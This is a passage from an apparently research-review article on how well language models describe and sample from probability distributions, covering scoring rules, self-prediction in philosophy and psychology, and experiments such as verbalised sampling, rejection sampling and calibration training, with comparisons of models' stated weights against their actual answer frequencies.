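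The errors can be substantial. In simulations under the quadratic rule, with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the best report was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. By the same measure, the stated weights in the colour example are 0.37 from the model's frequencies. The simulated situations were artificial, with a simple linear influence, so they don't show how strongly a real model's weights affect its answers.

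A better approach is to stop rewarding a report for its influence on the outcome. The trainer records the distribution of outcomes after one report, treats it as fixed, and finds the report that would have scored best against it. The trainer then repeats the process with the new report. In the bank example, the reports fall towards 10% if they start from 50% and rise towards 90% if they start from 70%. The final report is honest in both cases, but the starting point determines which of the two probabilities results. Training a model's stated weights against answers that developers have already collected resembles one round of this procedure.

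Other proposals change who makes the forecast or who checks it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks an expert what would follow from each possible action. The expert gains by steering the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Hudson shows that zero-sum scoring among several experts removes this incentive. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to yes/no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

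### Probabilities for one's own options

Some philosophers doubt that a person who is still deciding can have a probability for what they will choose. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the related view that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do.

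Betting gives one reason to take this seriously. The philosopher Frank Ramsey measured people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and a friend offers to sell a ticket that pays $10 if the diner orders red. A diner who has little preference between the two can buy the ticket for $9, order red and collect the $10. The price doesn't measure how likely the diner was to order red before the offer. Similarly, if a model has switched to answering "red" every time, a perfect score doesn't measure how it answered before. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) concludes that Spohn and Levi are right on Ramsey's account of belief, but that a trivial extension of the account makes them wrong. On this view, much of the disagreement is about terminology.

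Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disagrees with Spohn more directly. People who are deliberating don't know what they will do, and probability is the best theory of uncertainty. They can also compare how likely their options are. A diner can judge that ordering red wine is more likely than ordering red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers may reasonably think they are more likely to accept one of them after the employer adds $10,000 to the salary, even if their decision isn't final.

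Hájek also argues that a ban on such probabilities would spread to other beliefs. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has a probability for her worrying, he has one for his own choice, so the ban would rule out both. A person who already had a probability for a choice would also have to drop it when he started deliberating and regain it afterwards, without learning anything that justified either change.

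These examples make a complete ban hard to defend. Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view and a real puzzle behind it. The puzzle is how to use evidence about one's own likely behaviour. For example, someone deciding whether to quit smoking may know that most people who try will fail. If they treat this as a forecast of what they will do, they seem to give up on the decision, but it also seems irrational to ignore it.

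The dispute matters little for a language model's sampling frequencies when the answer is a single token, because the sampler makes the draw. Someone who accepts Spohn's view can still decide to roll a die and say it has a one-in-six chance of landing on four. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell likewise sets aside agents with a random decision procedure when asking whether full information would always make a free choice predictable. The dispute matters more when a model reasons at length before it answers, since the reasoning may settle on red before the sampler draws the answer, although the sampler also draws every token of the reasoning.

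Which run the weights describe matters more. If the model states its weights and chooses a colour in the same run, it can make the weights true by choosing accordingly, and the problem about bets returns. If the weights describe separate runs, they are more like a diner's forecast of next month's order. Defenders of the ban accept such forecasts because the diner isn't yet deliberating.

### How well people predict themselves

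Researchers have compared the probabilities people give for their own future actions with what those people later did. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) reports an experiment at the US Census Bureau in 1963 and 1964. Interviewers asked the same households whether they intended to buy a car or an appliance and how likely they were to buy one, and later recorded the purchases.

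The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases between households as the stated intentions did. Much of the advantage came from people who said they did not intend to buy. As a group, they account for most purchases, and the probabilities separated the fairly likely buyers among them from the rest. About 10% of respondents answered "don't know" to the question about intentions, but all of them gave a probability. Once Juster accounted for the probabilities, the intentions explained no further variation. The probabilities were too low on average, though, especially for cars.

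In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how little yes/no answers about intentions can tell us about behaviour, even if people know their own probabilities and answer honestly. Suppose people say yes whenever they think they are at least 50% likely to buy something, and 10% say yes. The share who buy could be as low as 5%, if everyone who said yes has a 50% chance of buying and nobody else buys. It could be almost as high as 55%, if everyone who said yes buys and everyone else has a chance just below 50%. The same limits would apply to a model that answers only yes or no when a user asks whether it would say "red".

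For two papers published in 1990, Robert Vallone, David Dunning and their colleagues asked people for numerical forecasts of their own and others' behaviour. Across more than 10,000 judgments, people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15%, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

People predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own, even though they know their own plans, according to an article in The Psychologist. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* reports that self-predictions and peer predictions correlate equally well with what happens later, but that people are too optimistic about themselves. People are therefore about as good as their peers at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, and correcting for optimism could remove much of their disadvantage. The equal correlations also mean that a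 self-forecast can track behaviour quite well without drawing on anything an outside observer lacks, so tests of language models need to compare self-forecasts with other models' forecasts.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found the same optimism in estimates of how long tasks would take. People underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When they thought aloud, they mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken before. In one study, the optimism disappeared among people who were told to connect their past experiences with the present task. A language model could similarly be shown a sample of its earlier answers, but its stated weights would then partly summarize that sample.

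Predicting their own behaviour can also change what people do. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Steven Sherman, about 4% of people agreed when a caller asked them to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Sherman had asked another group to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and 48% said they would. When they were later called, 31% agreed. The group's prediction was 17 percentage points too high for their own behaviour, but about 44 points too high for that of people who hadn't been asked to predict.

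Sherman's participants could remember their predictions and may have wanted to live up to them. A language model that starts each run with no record of earlier conversations can't do this, so its stated weights can affect its answers only if they appear in the same context or developers train the model on them.

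## Experiments on describing a distribution and sampling from it

In the simplest experiments, the prompt specifies the distribution, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Most models can state the probabilities almost perfectly, but when they generate one flip per run, the share of heads across runs is far from 70%.

Early studies gave mixed results. In 2023 Hopkins, Renda and Carbin found that models asked for random numbers return certain numbers too often. In 2024 Jia Gu, Liang Pang and colleagues tested five distributions, and their results suggested that leading models could approximate them. But Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* that the 2024 study collected all 100 numbers in one reply, which makes the task much easier.

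### Ten ways of asking GPT-4o

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared ten prompts on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Eight asked for a single answer, and the researchers sent each of these 200 times per target at temperature 1. The first was a plain request. The next six tried to correct the model's habits:

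- reporting how lopsided its earlier answers had been
- apologising for unclear instructions
- describing the problem in the third person
- naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it
- showing 20 sample answers in the right proportions
- telling it to reason silently before answering

The eighth prompt had the model work through a sampling algorithm in writing. The last two asked it to describe the distribution, either by listing 20 answers in the right proportions or by stating the probabilities.

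The eight single-answer prompts had average total variation distances of 0.43 to 0.52 from the five target distributions, while both descriptions averaged 0.03. The table compares the plain request and the descriptions with a model that always gives the most likely answer.

| Target | Plain request | Always the likeliest answer | List of 20 | Written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
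| Fair coin | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o's single answers therefore hardly varied. The written probabilities were practically perfect. Jang and colleagues scored them by having ordinary code draw 200 answers from them, and with so few draws, even answers drawn from exactly correct probabilities would be about 0.04 from the target on average.

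The algorithm failed because the model couldn't generate random numbers. For the 70/30 target, it had to assign A the range from 0 to 0.7 and B the range from 0.7 to 1, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and answer with the letter whose range contained it. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all 200 of its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of runs.

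Raising the temperature as far as OpenAI allows doesn't make GPT-4o follow an instruction to choose between A and B with a 70/30 split. With that instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the highest allowed, A would still be about 1,600 times as likely, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17. Without the instruction, A was only about 670 times as likely as B, so the instruction made B less likely.

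### A correct description can be a wrong self-report

For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o wrote weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and answered A in all 200 runs. The weights match the target exactly, so their score gap as a description of it is zero. As a forecast of the model's own answers, they have a total variation distance of 0.30 and a quadratic gap of 0.18, because the observed frequencies were 1 and 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have described the target less accurately but been a better forecast of the model's answers, with a quadratic gap of 0.02.

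The model's stated weights differ from its own sampling frequencies because they match the target distribution instead. This isn't a failure of self-knowledge, since the question was about the target. The prompt already contained the numbers 0.7 and 0.3, so the model only had to repeat them, though Jang and colleagues describe the gap as one between what a model knows and what it does.

Their experiment with opinion surveys is a better test of knowledge, because the model had to supply the percentages itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 imaginary respondents, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it wrote the percentages it expected for the whole population. The average distance from the real results was 0.46 for the imaginary respondents' combined answers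 and 0.22 for the written percentages. Even on the 25 questions where the written percentages were least accurate, they were closer than the combined answers, at 0.34 against 0.49.

GPT-4o's answers varied little when it simulated the same respondent repeatedly. Jang and colleagues ran each of 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times, and in 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Choosing simulated respondents to match the people who had answered each question didn't help.

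The researchers also compared the descriptions from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, with its own combined answers when playing Americans. The average distance was 0.51, about twice the distance between the descriptions and the real survey results (0.24). Qwen3-8B's percentages therefore described American opinion much more accurately than they described the model's own answers.

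### Other models and the effect of post-training

Jang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five other models. The table gives each model's favourite number from 1 to 100 and its average distance from the same five targets.

| Model | Favourite number (share of runs) | Single answers | List of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.29 | 0.00 |
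| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.39 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, although its single answers were still far from the targets. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all six, and given the difference between the two OpenAI models, the gap may not be the same size in them.

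Post-training causes much of the problem. In three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance from the targets was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. The gap appeared even in Mistral, which has no publicly described training on human preferences. In another family, OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar increase in Qwen2.5.

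The base models saw three worked examples in their prompts and the instruction-tuned models saw none, which could explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues also gave both versions of Qwen2.5 the same prompt and added the changes from instruction tuning a quarter at a time. The distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. Adding another quarter, which goes beyond the released instruction-tuned model, raised it to 0.52.

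### The order of the options

How often a model picks an option can depend on where that option appears in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and it favoured "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right". The target distribution is 20% for each option in both orders, but a model that correctly reported its own sampling frequencies would have to give different weights for each order.

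In another test, Gu and colleagues told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. In 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who had seen these choices could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had chosen evenly.

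Models differ in which answer position they favour. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer spread evenly across A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B in 47% of the questions and at D in 5.5%. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, put it at C in 55% and at A in 4.5%.

Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity to partly correct the problem. On 13 of the survey questions, varying the order of the options between requests reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the Pew results from 0.48 to 0.42. Varying the wording and layout as well reduced the average across all 100 questions from 0.46 to 0.36. The changes also brought differences between the imaginary Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so they didn't just add noise. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Researchers testing self-reports therefore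 have to state whether the direct prompt uses a fixed or random order, since the same model may give almost identical answers with a fixed order but vary considerably with a random one.

### One long list and many separate requests

Zhao and colleagues compared the two ways of collecting answers on a larger scale. They asked 11 models for numbers from 15 distributions, such as a coin with a 70% bias and the normal distribution. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in one reply and another 1,000 in separate requests. The researchers then applied a statistical test that a perfect sampler would pass 99% of the time.

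When models sampled in one long reply, the best model passed for six of the 15 distributions and the typical model passed for one. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed for none and the other passed for one. The test is strict enough that, with 1,000 flips, a coin that should land heads 70% of the time fails if its share of heads is off by more than about 3.7 percentage points. But the errors with separate requests were also large. For an even spread between 0 and 1, the average distance the numbers would have to move to match the target was about 0.01 in a long reply and about 0.15 in separate requests, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

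Matching a distribution is easier in a long reply because the model can see its earlier answers and balance them. Jang and colleagues showed this by changing the length of the list. When GPT-4o listed one coin flip per reply, its distance from a fair coin was 0.45. With two flips per reply, the distance was zero because each list contained one head and one tail. However, the lists weren't random. For each target, ten separate lists of 20 answers had almost the same order, and the fair-coin lists mostly alternated between heads and tails.

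Gu and colleagues found similar patterns in much longer lists. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated a cycle of ten digits, which gives each digit the right frequency but makes the next one easy to predict. Models also tended to produce the wrong number of values when asked for 1,024. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as lists grew beyond about 1,000 numbers.

A list of this kind therefore describes a distribution answer by answer. Its proportions may be close to the named target, but they don't estimate how often the model gives each answer in separate runs. Someone who wants those frequencies can't save money by asking for 100 answers at once.

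### Supplying the randomness

Models are much better at using a random number than at generating one. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and asked it to pick one of seven colours with equal probability. The model multiplied the number by seven, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, picked the fifth colour, purple. When each request included a new random number, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both passed a test of whether they chose evenly among ten digits, which they had failed without one.

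Letting the model run code also works if the code's random number generator starts from a different state each time. In the researchers' setup, the generator started from the same state in separate requests, so the results repeated. Telling the model to set the starting state from the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, supply the randomness through *verbalised rejection sampling*. Rejection sampling is a standard technique that starts with draws from an easy distribution and discards some of them, so that the rest follow a different distribution. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time:

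1. Ordinary code flips a fair coin.
2. A prompt describes the target coin and the fair coin, gives the result of the flip, and asks the model whether to accept it.
3. If the model accepts the flip, it becomes the answer. If the model rejects it, the code flips again and sends a new prompt.

The chance of accepting a result should be proportional to its target probability divided by its probability under the fair coin. These ratios are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for tails. Dividing both by the larger one, M = 1.5, gives acceptance probabilities of 1 for heads and 1/3 for tails. Out of 600 fair flips, the model should accept all 300 heads and 100 of the 300 tails, so 75% of the accepted flips are heads.

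The model still has to accept a third of the tails at random, which is the kind of task it does badly. But the fair flips reduce the effect of its mistakes. If it accepts only 20% of the tails, 300 heads and 60 tails remain, and the share of heads is 83%. An error of 13 percentage points in the decision becomes one of 8 points in the result. In general, if a is the correct chance of accepting tails and a′ is the model's actual chance, the final error is

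|a′ − a| / ((1 + a)(1 + a′))

which is never larger than the error in the decision.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method with 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 and collected 100 answers for each. The table gives the average error in percentage points across four wordings of the target.

| Model | Direct request | Verbalised rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.8 | 10.9 |
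| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.1 | 5.4 |

Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 3 points with 100 answers, so three of the models came fairly close. Simpler changes were less reliable. For Llama, stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of just one halved the error of direct requests, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

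To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the fair flips, Xiao and colleagues ran a version where the proposed flip was always the same. They adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the probability they wanted. Llama's average error was 11.7 points, which fell between its errors with direct requests and with the full method. GPT-4.1 nano did worse than with direct requests. Explaining the correct formula to the models didn't improve the full method. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the fair flips, which ordinary code supplies. Code could also produce the biased flips directly and exactly, so the method is mainly useful when a model has to make the final decision in words.

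The paper also proves when the method's worst-case error is smaller than that of direct requests. The proof assumes that the model always accepts when it should, that its other acceptance probabilities are off by at most c, and that its direct answers are off by up to the same c. If Q is the fair coin's probability of the result that the model should sometimes reject, the total variation distance from the target is at most

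QMc / (1 − QMc)

This is smaller than c if c is less than 1/(QM) − 1. In the example, QM is 0.75, so the guarantee holds for errors of up to 33 percentage points. For a coin that should land heads 95% of the time, it holds only up to about 5 points.

The assumption of equal errors is the most doubtful, because deciding whether to accept a flip is a different task from naming one. In one logged run for the 75% coin, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept tails a third of the time. It then noted that it had no random number generator and rejected the flip because a third is less than a half. A model that always reasoned this way would accept only heads, so the method would do no better than always answering "heads".

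The same habit would cause a smaller error with a 60% coin. The model should accept two thirds of the tails, but the habit would make it accept all of them and produce 50% heads. The error would be 10 points, compared with 40 for always answering "heads".

### Training models to sample

Developers can also train a model to draw better samples. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 1,988 requests, each for one random number. The requests covered 24 kinds of distribution and specified the distribution's parameters.

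The researchers compared two training methods. The first gives the model the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the possible answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.625 and 2 with probability 0.375. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the model's own. The second method draws numbers from the target distribution and trains the model to reproduce them, using the logarithmic loss. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, both methods reward the model most for matching the target exactly. The second method used about ten times as many training steps.

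Both methods worked about equally well. On 12 kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, they typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four. One of these distributions had four peaks, although none of the training distributions had more than one peak inside its range. The improvement held when the prompt was reworded. No choice of temperature made the original models' answers both as valid and as accurate as those of the trained models.

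Training of this kind can make a model's self-reports accurate without improving its knowledge of itself. If a model learns to answer A in 70% of runs when the prompt asks for 70%, it can copy the 0.7 from the prompt and correctly state both the requested probability and its own sampling frequency. A test of self-knowledge would then need prompts that don't state the target.

The training also affected answers to open requests, such as one for a random city. Baldelli and colleagues sent 102 of these requests 100 times each. With the first method, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B. When asked for a weekday, Qwen3-14B said Wednesday 80% of the time before training, while its most common answer after training came up about 40% of the time. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers under both methods, but Qwen3-0.6B and the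 two Llama models gave less varied ones.

More variety wasn't always useful. Eight models improved on NoveltyBench, which rewards answers for being both different and good. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but its score there fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with the first method and to 2.6 with the second. The first method also made seven of the models worse at writing quiz questions in the required format.

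Each method lowered the average score on a set of general tests for nine of the 12 models, although some of the larger ones improved. Scores fell most consistently on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through a problem before answering.

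## Experiments on weights attached to lists of candidate answers

A model can copy the number when a prompt says that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but for a request such as "Name a US state" it has to supply both the candidate answers and their weights. Researchers have compared such weights with text corpora, human populations and correct answers, but rarely with how often the model itself gives each answer.

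### Verbalised sampling

The best-known method is *verbalised sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues. They ask the model for five possible responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full distribution. They then add an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear. In a variant, they ask only for unusual responses, each with a probability below 0.10.

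Asking for a weighted list is meant to produce more varied answers. In the paper's opening example, five direct requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A weighted list contains five different jokes, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. The list is a poor forecast of the model's answer to a direct request, because it omits the joke that all five requests produced and gives a total of 0.47 to jokes that never came up.

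Zhang and colleagues trace the repetition to raters who favour typical text, which makes post-training sharpen the base model's probabilities. The bias is modest in any one comparison, but training applies it repeatedly. When two answers were equally correct, an answer one standard deviation more typical had 42–47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other collections of preference data, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52–62% of pairs, depending on the collection and the base model used to measure typicality.

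### The argument that weights recover the base model

The theory assumes an extreme form of mode collapse, in which a post-trained model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. A direct prompt always produces the joke that is most probable under the base model. A request for a plain list always produces the same list, and picking from it at random gives every joke on it an equal chance. A request for a weighted list also produces the same list every time, but the user can pick each joke with the probability written beside it. The jokes vary again because the random choice now happens outside the model.

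To show that this can reproduce the base model's distribution, the proof supposes that the list contains every possible answer. Let p_i be the weight of answer i, and π_i the probability that the base model would give that answer to the direct prompt. The proof sets p_i = π_i for every answer. Picking by weight then gives

P(answer i) = p_i = π_i

The proof therefore depends on the weights being accurate, which Zhang and colleagues call a strong assumption. They add a bound for imperfect weights: if every p_i is within ε of π_i, the chance of picking each answer is also within ε of π_i.

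If p_i were set to any other distribution, such as survey results or the model's own sampling frequencies, the same proof would show that a weighted list can reproduce it. A plain list can't reproduce these distributions because it can't make one answer likelier than another. But only experiments can show whether a model actually writes the base model's probabilities.

The bound also allows a large total error. Suppose the base model gives each of the 50 states a probability of 0.02, and the list gives half of them 0.03 and the other half 0.01. Every weight is within 0.01 of the right value, but the total variation distance is 0.25.

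For jokes and stories, it isn't clear what a weight refers to. If a joke is 20 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of one half, the exact joke has a probability of about one in a million. A weight of 0.12 makes sense only for a kind of joke, such as jokes about espresso, and the prompt gives no rule for sorting jokes into kinds.

If the theory is right, weights that recover the base model's distribution over answers must misstate the post-trained model's own sampling frequencies, because the post-trained model always gives the same answer.

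Some evidence suggests that weighted lists recover some of the variety lost in post-training. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an openly published model with 70 billion parameters, write poems after each stage of post-training. They scored variety as one minus the average similarity between poems. The base model scored 45%. After preference training, the model scored 11% with the direct prompt and about 30% with weighted lists. But a model can have about as much variety as its base without writing each kind of poem as often as the base did.

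### Weights compared with a text corpus

The experiment with US states tested the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues searched RedPajama's roughly 900 million web documents for each state's name and compared the resulting shares with three sets of answers: 500 replies to the direct prompt, ten plain lists of all the states, and the average weights from ten weighted lists. The table shows each set's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus shares.

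| Method | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 14.89 | 16.16 |
| Plain list | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Weighted list | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The very large divergences for the direct prompt are a poor measure of how far off its answers were. The divergence is infinite if the model never names a state, so the calculation must have replaced the zeros with some small number. If every state had appeared at least once in the 500 replies, the lowest possible frequency would be 1 in 500, and the divergence could not exceed ln 500, or about 6.2. Any larger figure depends on the number that replaced the zeros.

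A fairer comparison is with the plain lists, which named each state equally often. The models' weights diverged about 70% less from the corpus shares than equal weights would, so they clearly contain some information about how often text mentions each state. They were also slightly too even, with a divergence from an even split of 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for Claude, compared with 0.44 for the corpus shares. A mild bias toward equal weights, like the one in people, would have this effect, but so would averaging ten lists that disagree. Averaging also cancels some of the errors in individual lists, so a user who asks once may get worse weights.

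The corpus is an imperfect stand-in for the base model, because how often a name occurs on the web is different from how often a base model would give it when asked for a state. New York, California and Washington were the three most frequent names, but New York and Washington are also cities, and Washington was also a president. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is a proxy and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. With an openly published model, a researcher could read the probabilities directly from the base model.

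As a self-report, the weights were far off, since Claude answered "California" in 95% of its replies to the direct prompt.

An-Sheng Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that Zhang and colleagues also examined countries and programming languages, this time by correlating each answer's weight with its frequency in a corpus. Correlation is a lenient test because it ignores how flat or steep the weights are. In the colour example, the stated weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a correlation of 0.99 with the true frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.30.

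### Experiments that count answers and ignore the weights

In most of their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked for weights but measured only the answers. One experiment used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each. Eight models gave 100 answers to each question, and the researchers counted how often each answer appeared. Direct prompts produced 10% of the valid answers, with an average divergence from corpus frequencies of 14.4. Plain lists produced 64%, with a divergence of 4.3, and weighted lists produced 67%, with a divergence of 3.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Also asking for weights changed which answers the models listed and improved both measures slightly.

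Adding weights to the lists increased variety more for stories than for jokes. Human raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompts, 2.93 with plain lists and 3.01 with weighted lists. Stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all of their gain came from adding the weights.

A dice test also counted answers. Models simulated 600 rolls of a fair die, five at a time when the method used lists. The average divergence from an even distribution was 0.93 for direct prompts, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for weighted lists. Rolling a fair die 600 times would give an average of about 0.004. The correct weight for every roll is one sixth, but the test did not measure whether the models wrote that.

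As with the lists of coin flips, nearly equal counts don't mean that the rolls were random. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 120 plain lists of five rolls. Four of the six numbers appeared exactly 120 times, and the other two appeared 117 times and 3 times. The model almost certainly wrote the same five numbers, once each, in nearly every list. With weighted lists, each number appeared between 70 and 120 times.

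One experiment did use the weights to choose answers. Nine models played people whom GPT-4.1 was trying to persuade to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies with weights, and the software picked one. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' final donations with those of real people, using the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. This measure ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

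| How the reply was chosen | Average difference from human donations |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt, one reply | 0.39 |
| Plain list | 0.29 |
| Weighted list of five, picked by weight | 0.25 |
| Weighted list of any length, picked with equal chances | 0.20 |

For all nine models, ignoring the weights worked better than using them. The comparison isn't clean, because the model chose the list length in one version and the researchers fixed it at five in the other. They had selected these two combinations because both balanced quality and variety well. Still, if the weights accurately described how people respond, picking by weight should have worked better.

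### Seven ways of asking for a probability

Zhang and colleagues also tried seven definitions of the number the model should write beside each answer. The table shows the number each definition gives for a two-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.25.

| Name | What the prompt asks for | Correct number |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | How likely the response would be | 0.25 |
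| Explicit | Its probability given the prompt, relative to the full distribution | 0.25 |
| Relative | Its relative likelihood given the prompt | Depends on the scale |
| Percentage | The explicit probability as a percentage | 25% |
| Confidence | How representative or typical it is | Not defined |
| Perplexity | The inverse of the average token probability (a geometric mean) | 2 |
| Negative log-likelihood | The sum of −ln p over its tokens | 1.39 |

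In an early version of the paper, submitted to the conference ICLR, Zhang and colleagues write that they made this comparison partly to find out which wording best reflects the distribution learned in pre-training. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to continue poems and answer open-ended questions, then measured the variety and quality of the poems and the coverage, precision and divergence of the answers. No wording was clearly best. "Explicit" did slightly better with a single request, while "confidence" often did better when the model produced its lists over several turns.

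The small differences are informative because the seven numbers mean different things. Perplexity and negative log-likelihood get smaller as an answer gets more probable. Perplexity also depends on length. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100 if it is one token long and 10 if it is two. If models produce similar lists whichever number they have to write, the variety probably doesn't depend on their calculating that number correctly. The results are therefore little evidence of which wording gives the most accurate weights.

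Changing the maximum probability that the prompt allows has a clearer effect. Poems, stories and jokes generally became more varied as Zhang and colleagues lowered this limit from 1 to 0.001. On open questions, GPT-4.1 covered the largest number of valid answers with a limit near 0.1 and fewer at 0.01. Limits below 0.01 often produced no answers. A low limit evidently works as a request for something unusual. Nobody checked whether an answer labelled "below 0.05" came up in fewer than 5% of runs.

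The phrase "given the input prompt" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the request for a joke or to the longer prompt that asks for five jokes with probabilities.

### Weights on probability estimates

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the candidate answers are probabilities. The model reads a short description of a scene and judges how likely a statement about it is to be true, then judges it again in a separate conversation that adds one sentence. For example, if people on a wet street are holding umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The model gives a single probability in one version of the test and five estimates in the other. It weights each estimate by how likely it thinks that estimate is, and the weights add up to 1.

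A weight of 0.4 beside an estimate of 85% therefore describes the model's support for the number 85%, not a 40% chance of something happening in the scene. Jhang compared three ways of combining the estimates to get the event's probability: taking the estimate with the largest weight, averaging by weight, and averaging with equal weights. Here is an invented example in which the added sentence makes the statement more likely.

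| | Estimates | Weights | Largest weight | Weighted average | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After | 40, 60, 75, 85, 90% | 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| Change | | | 25 points | 18 points | 10 points |

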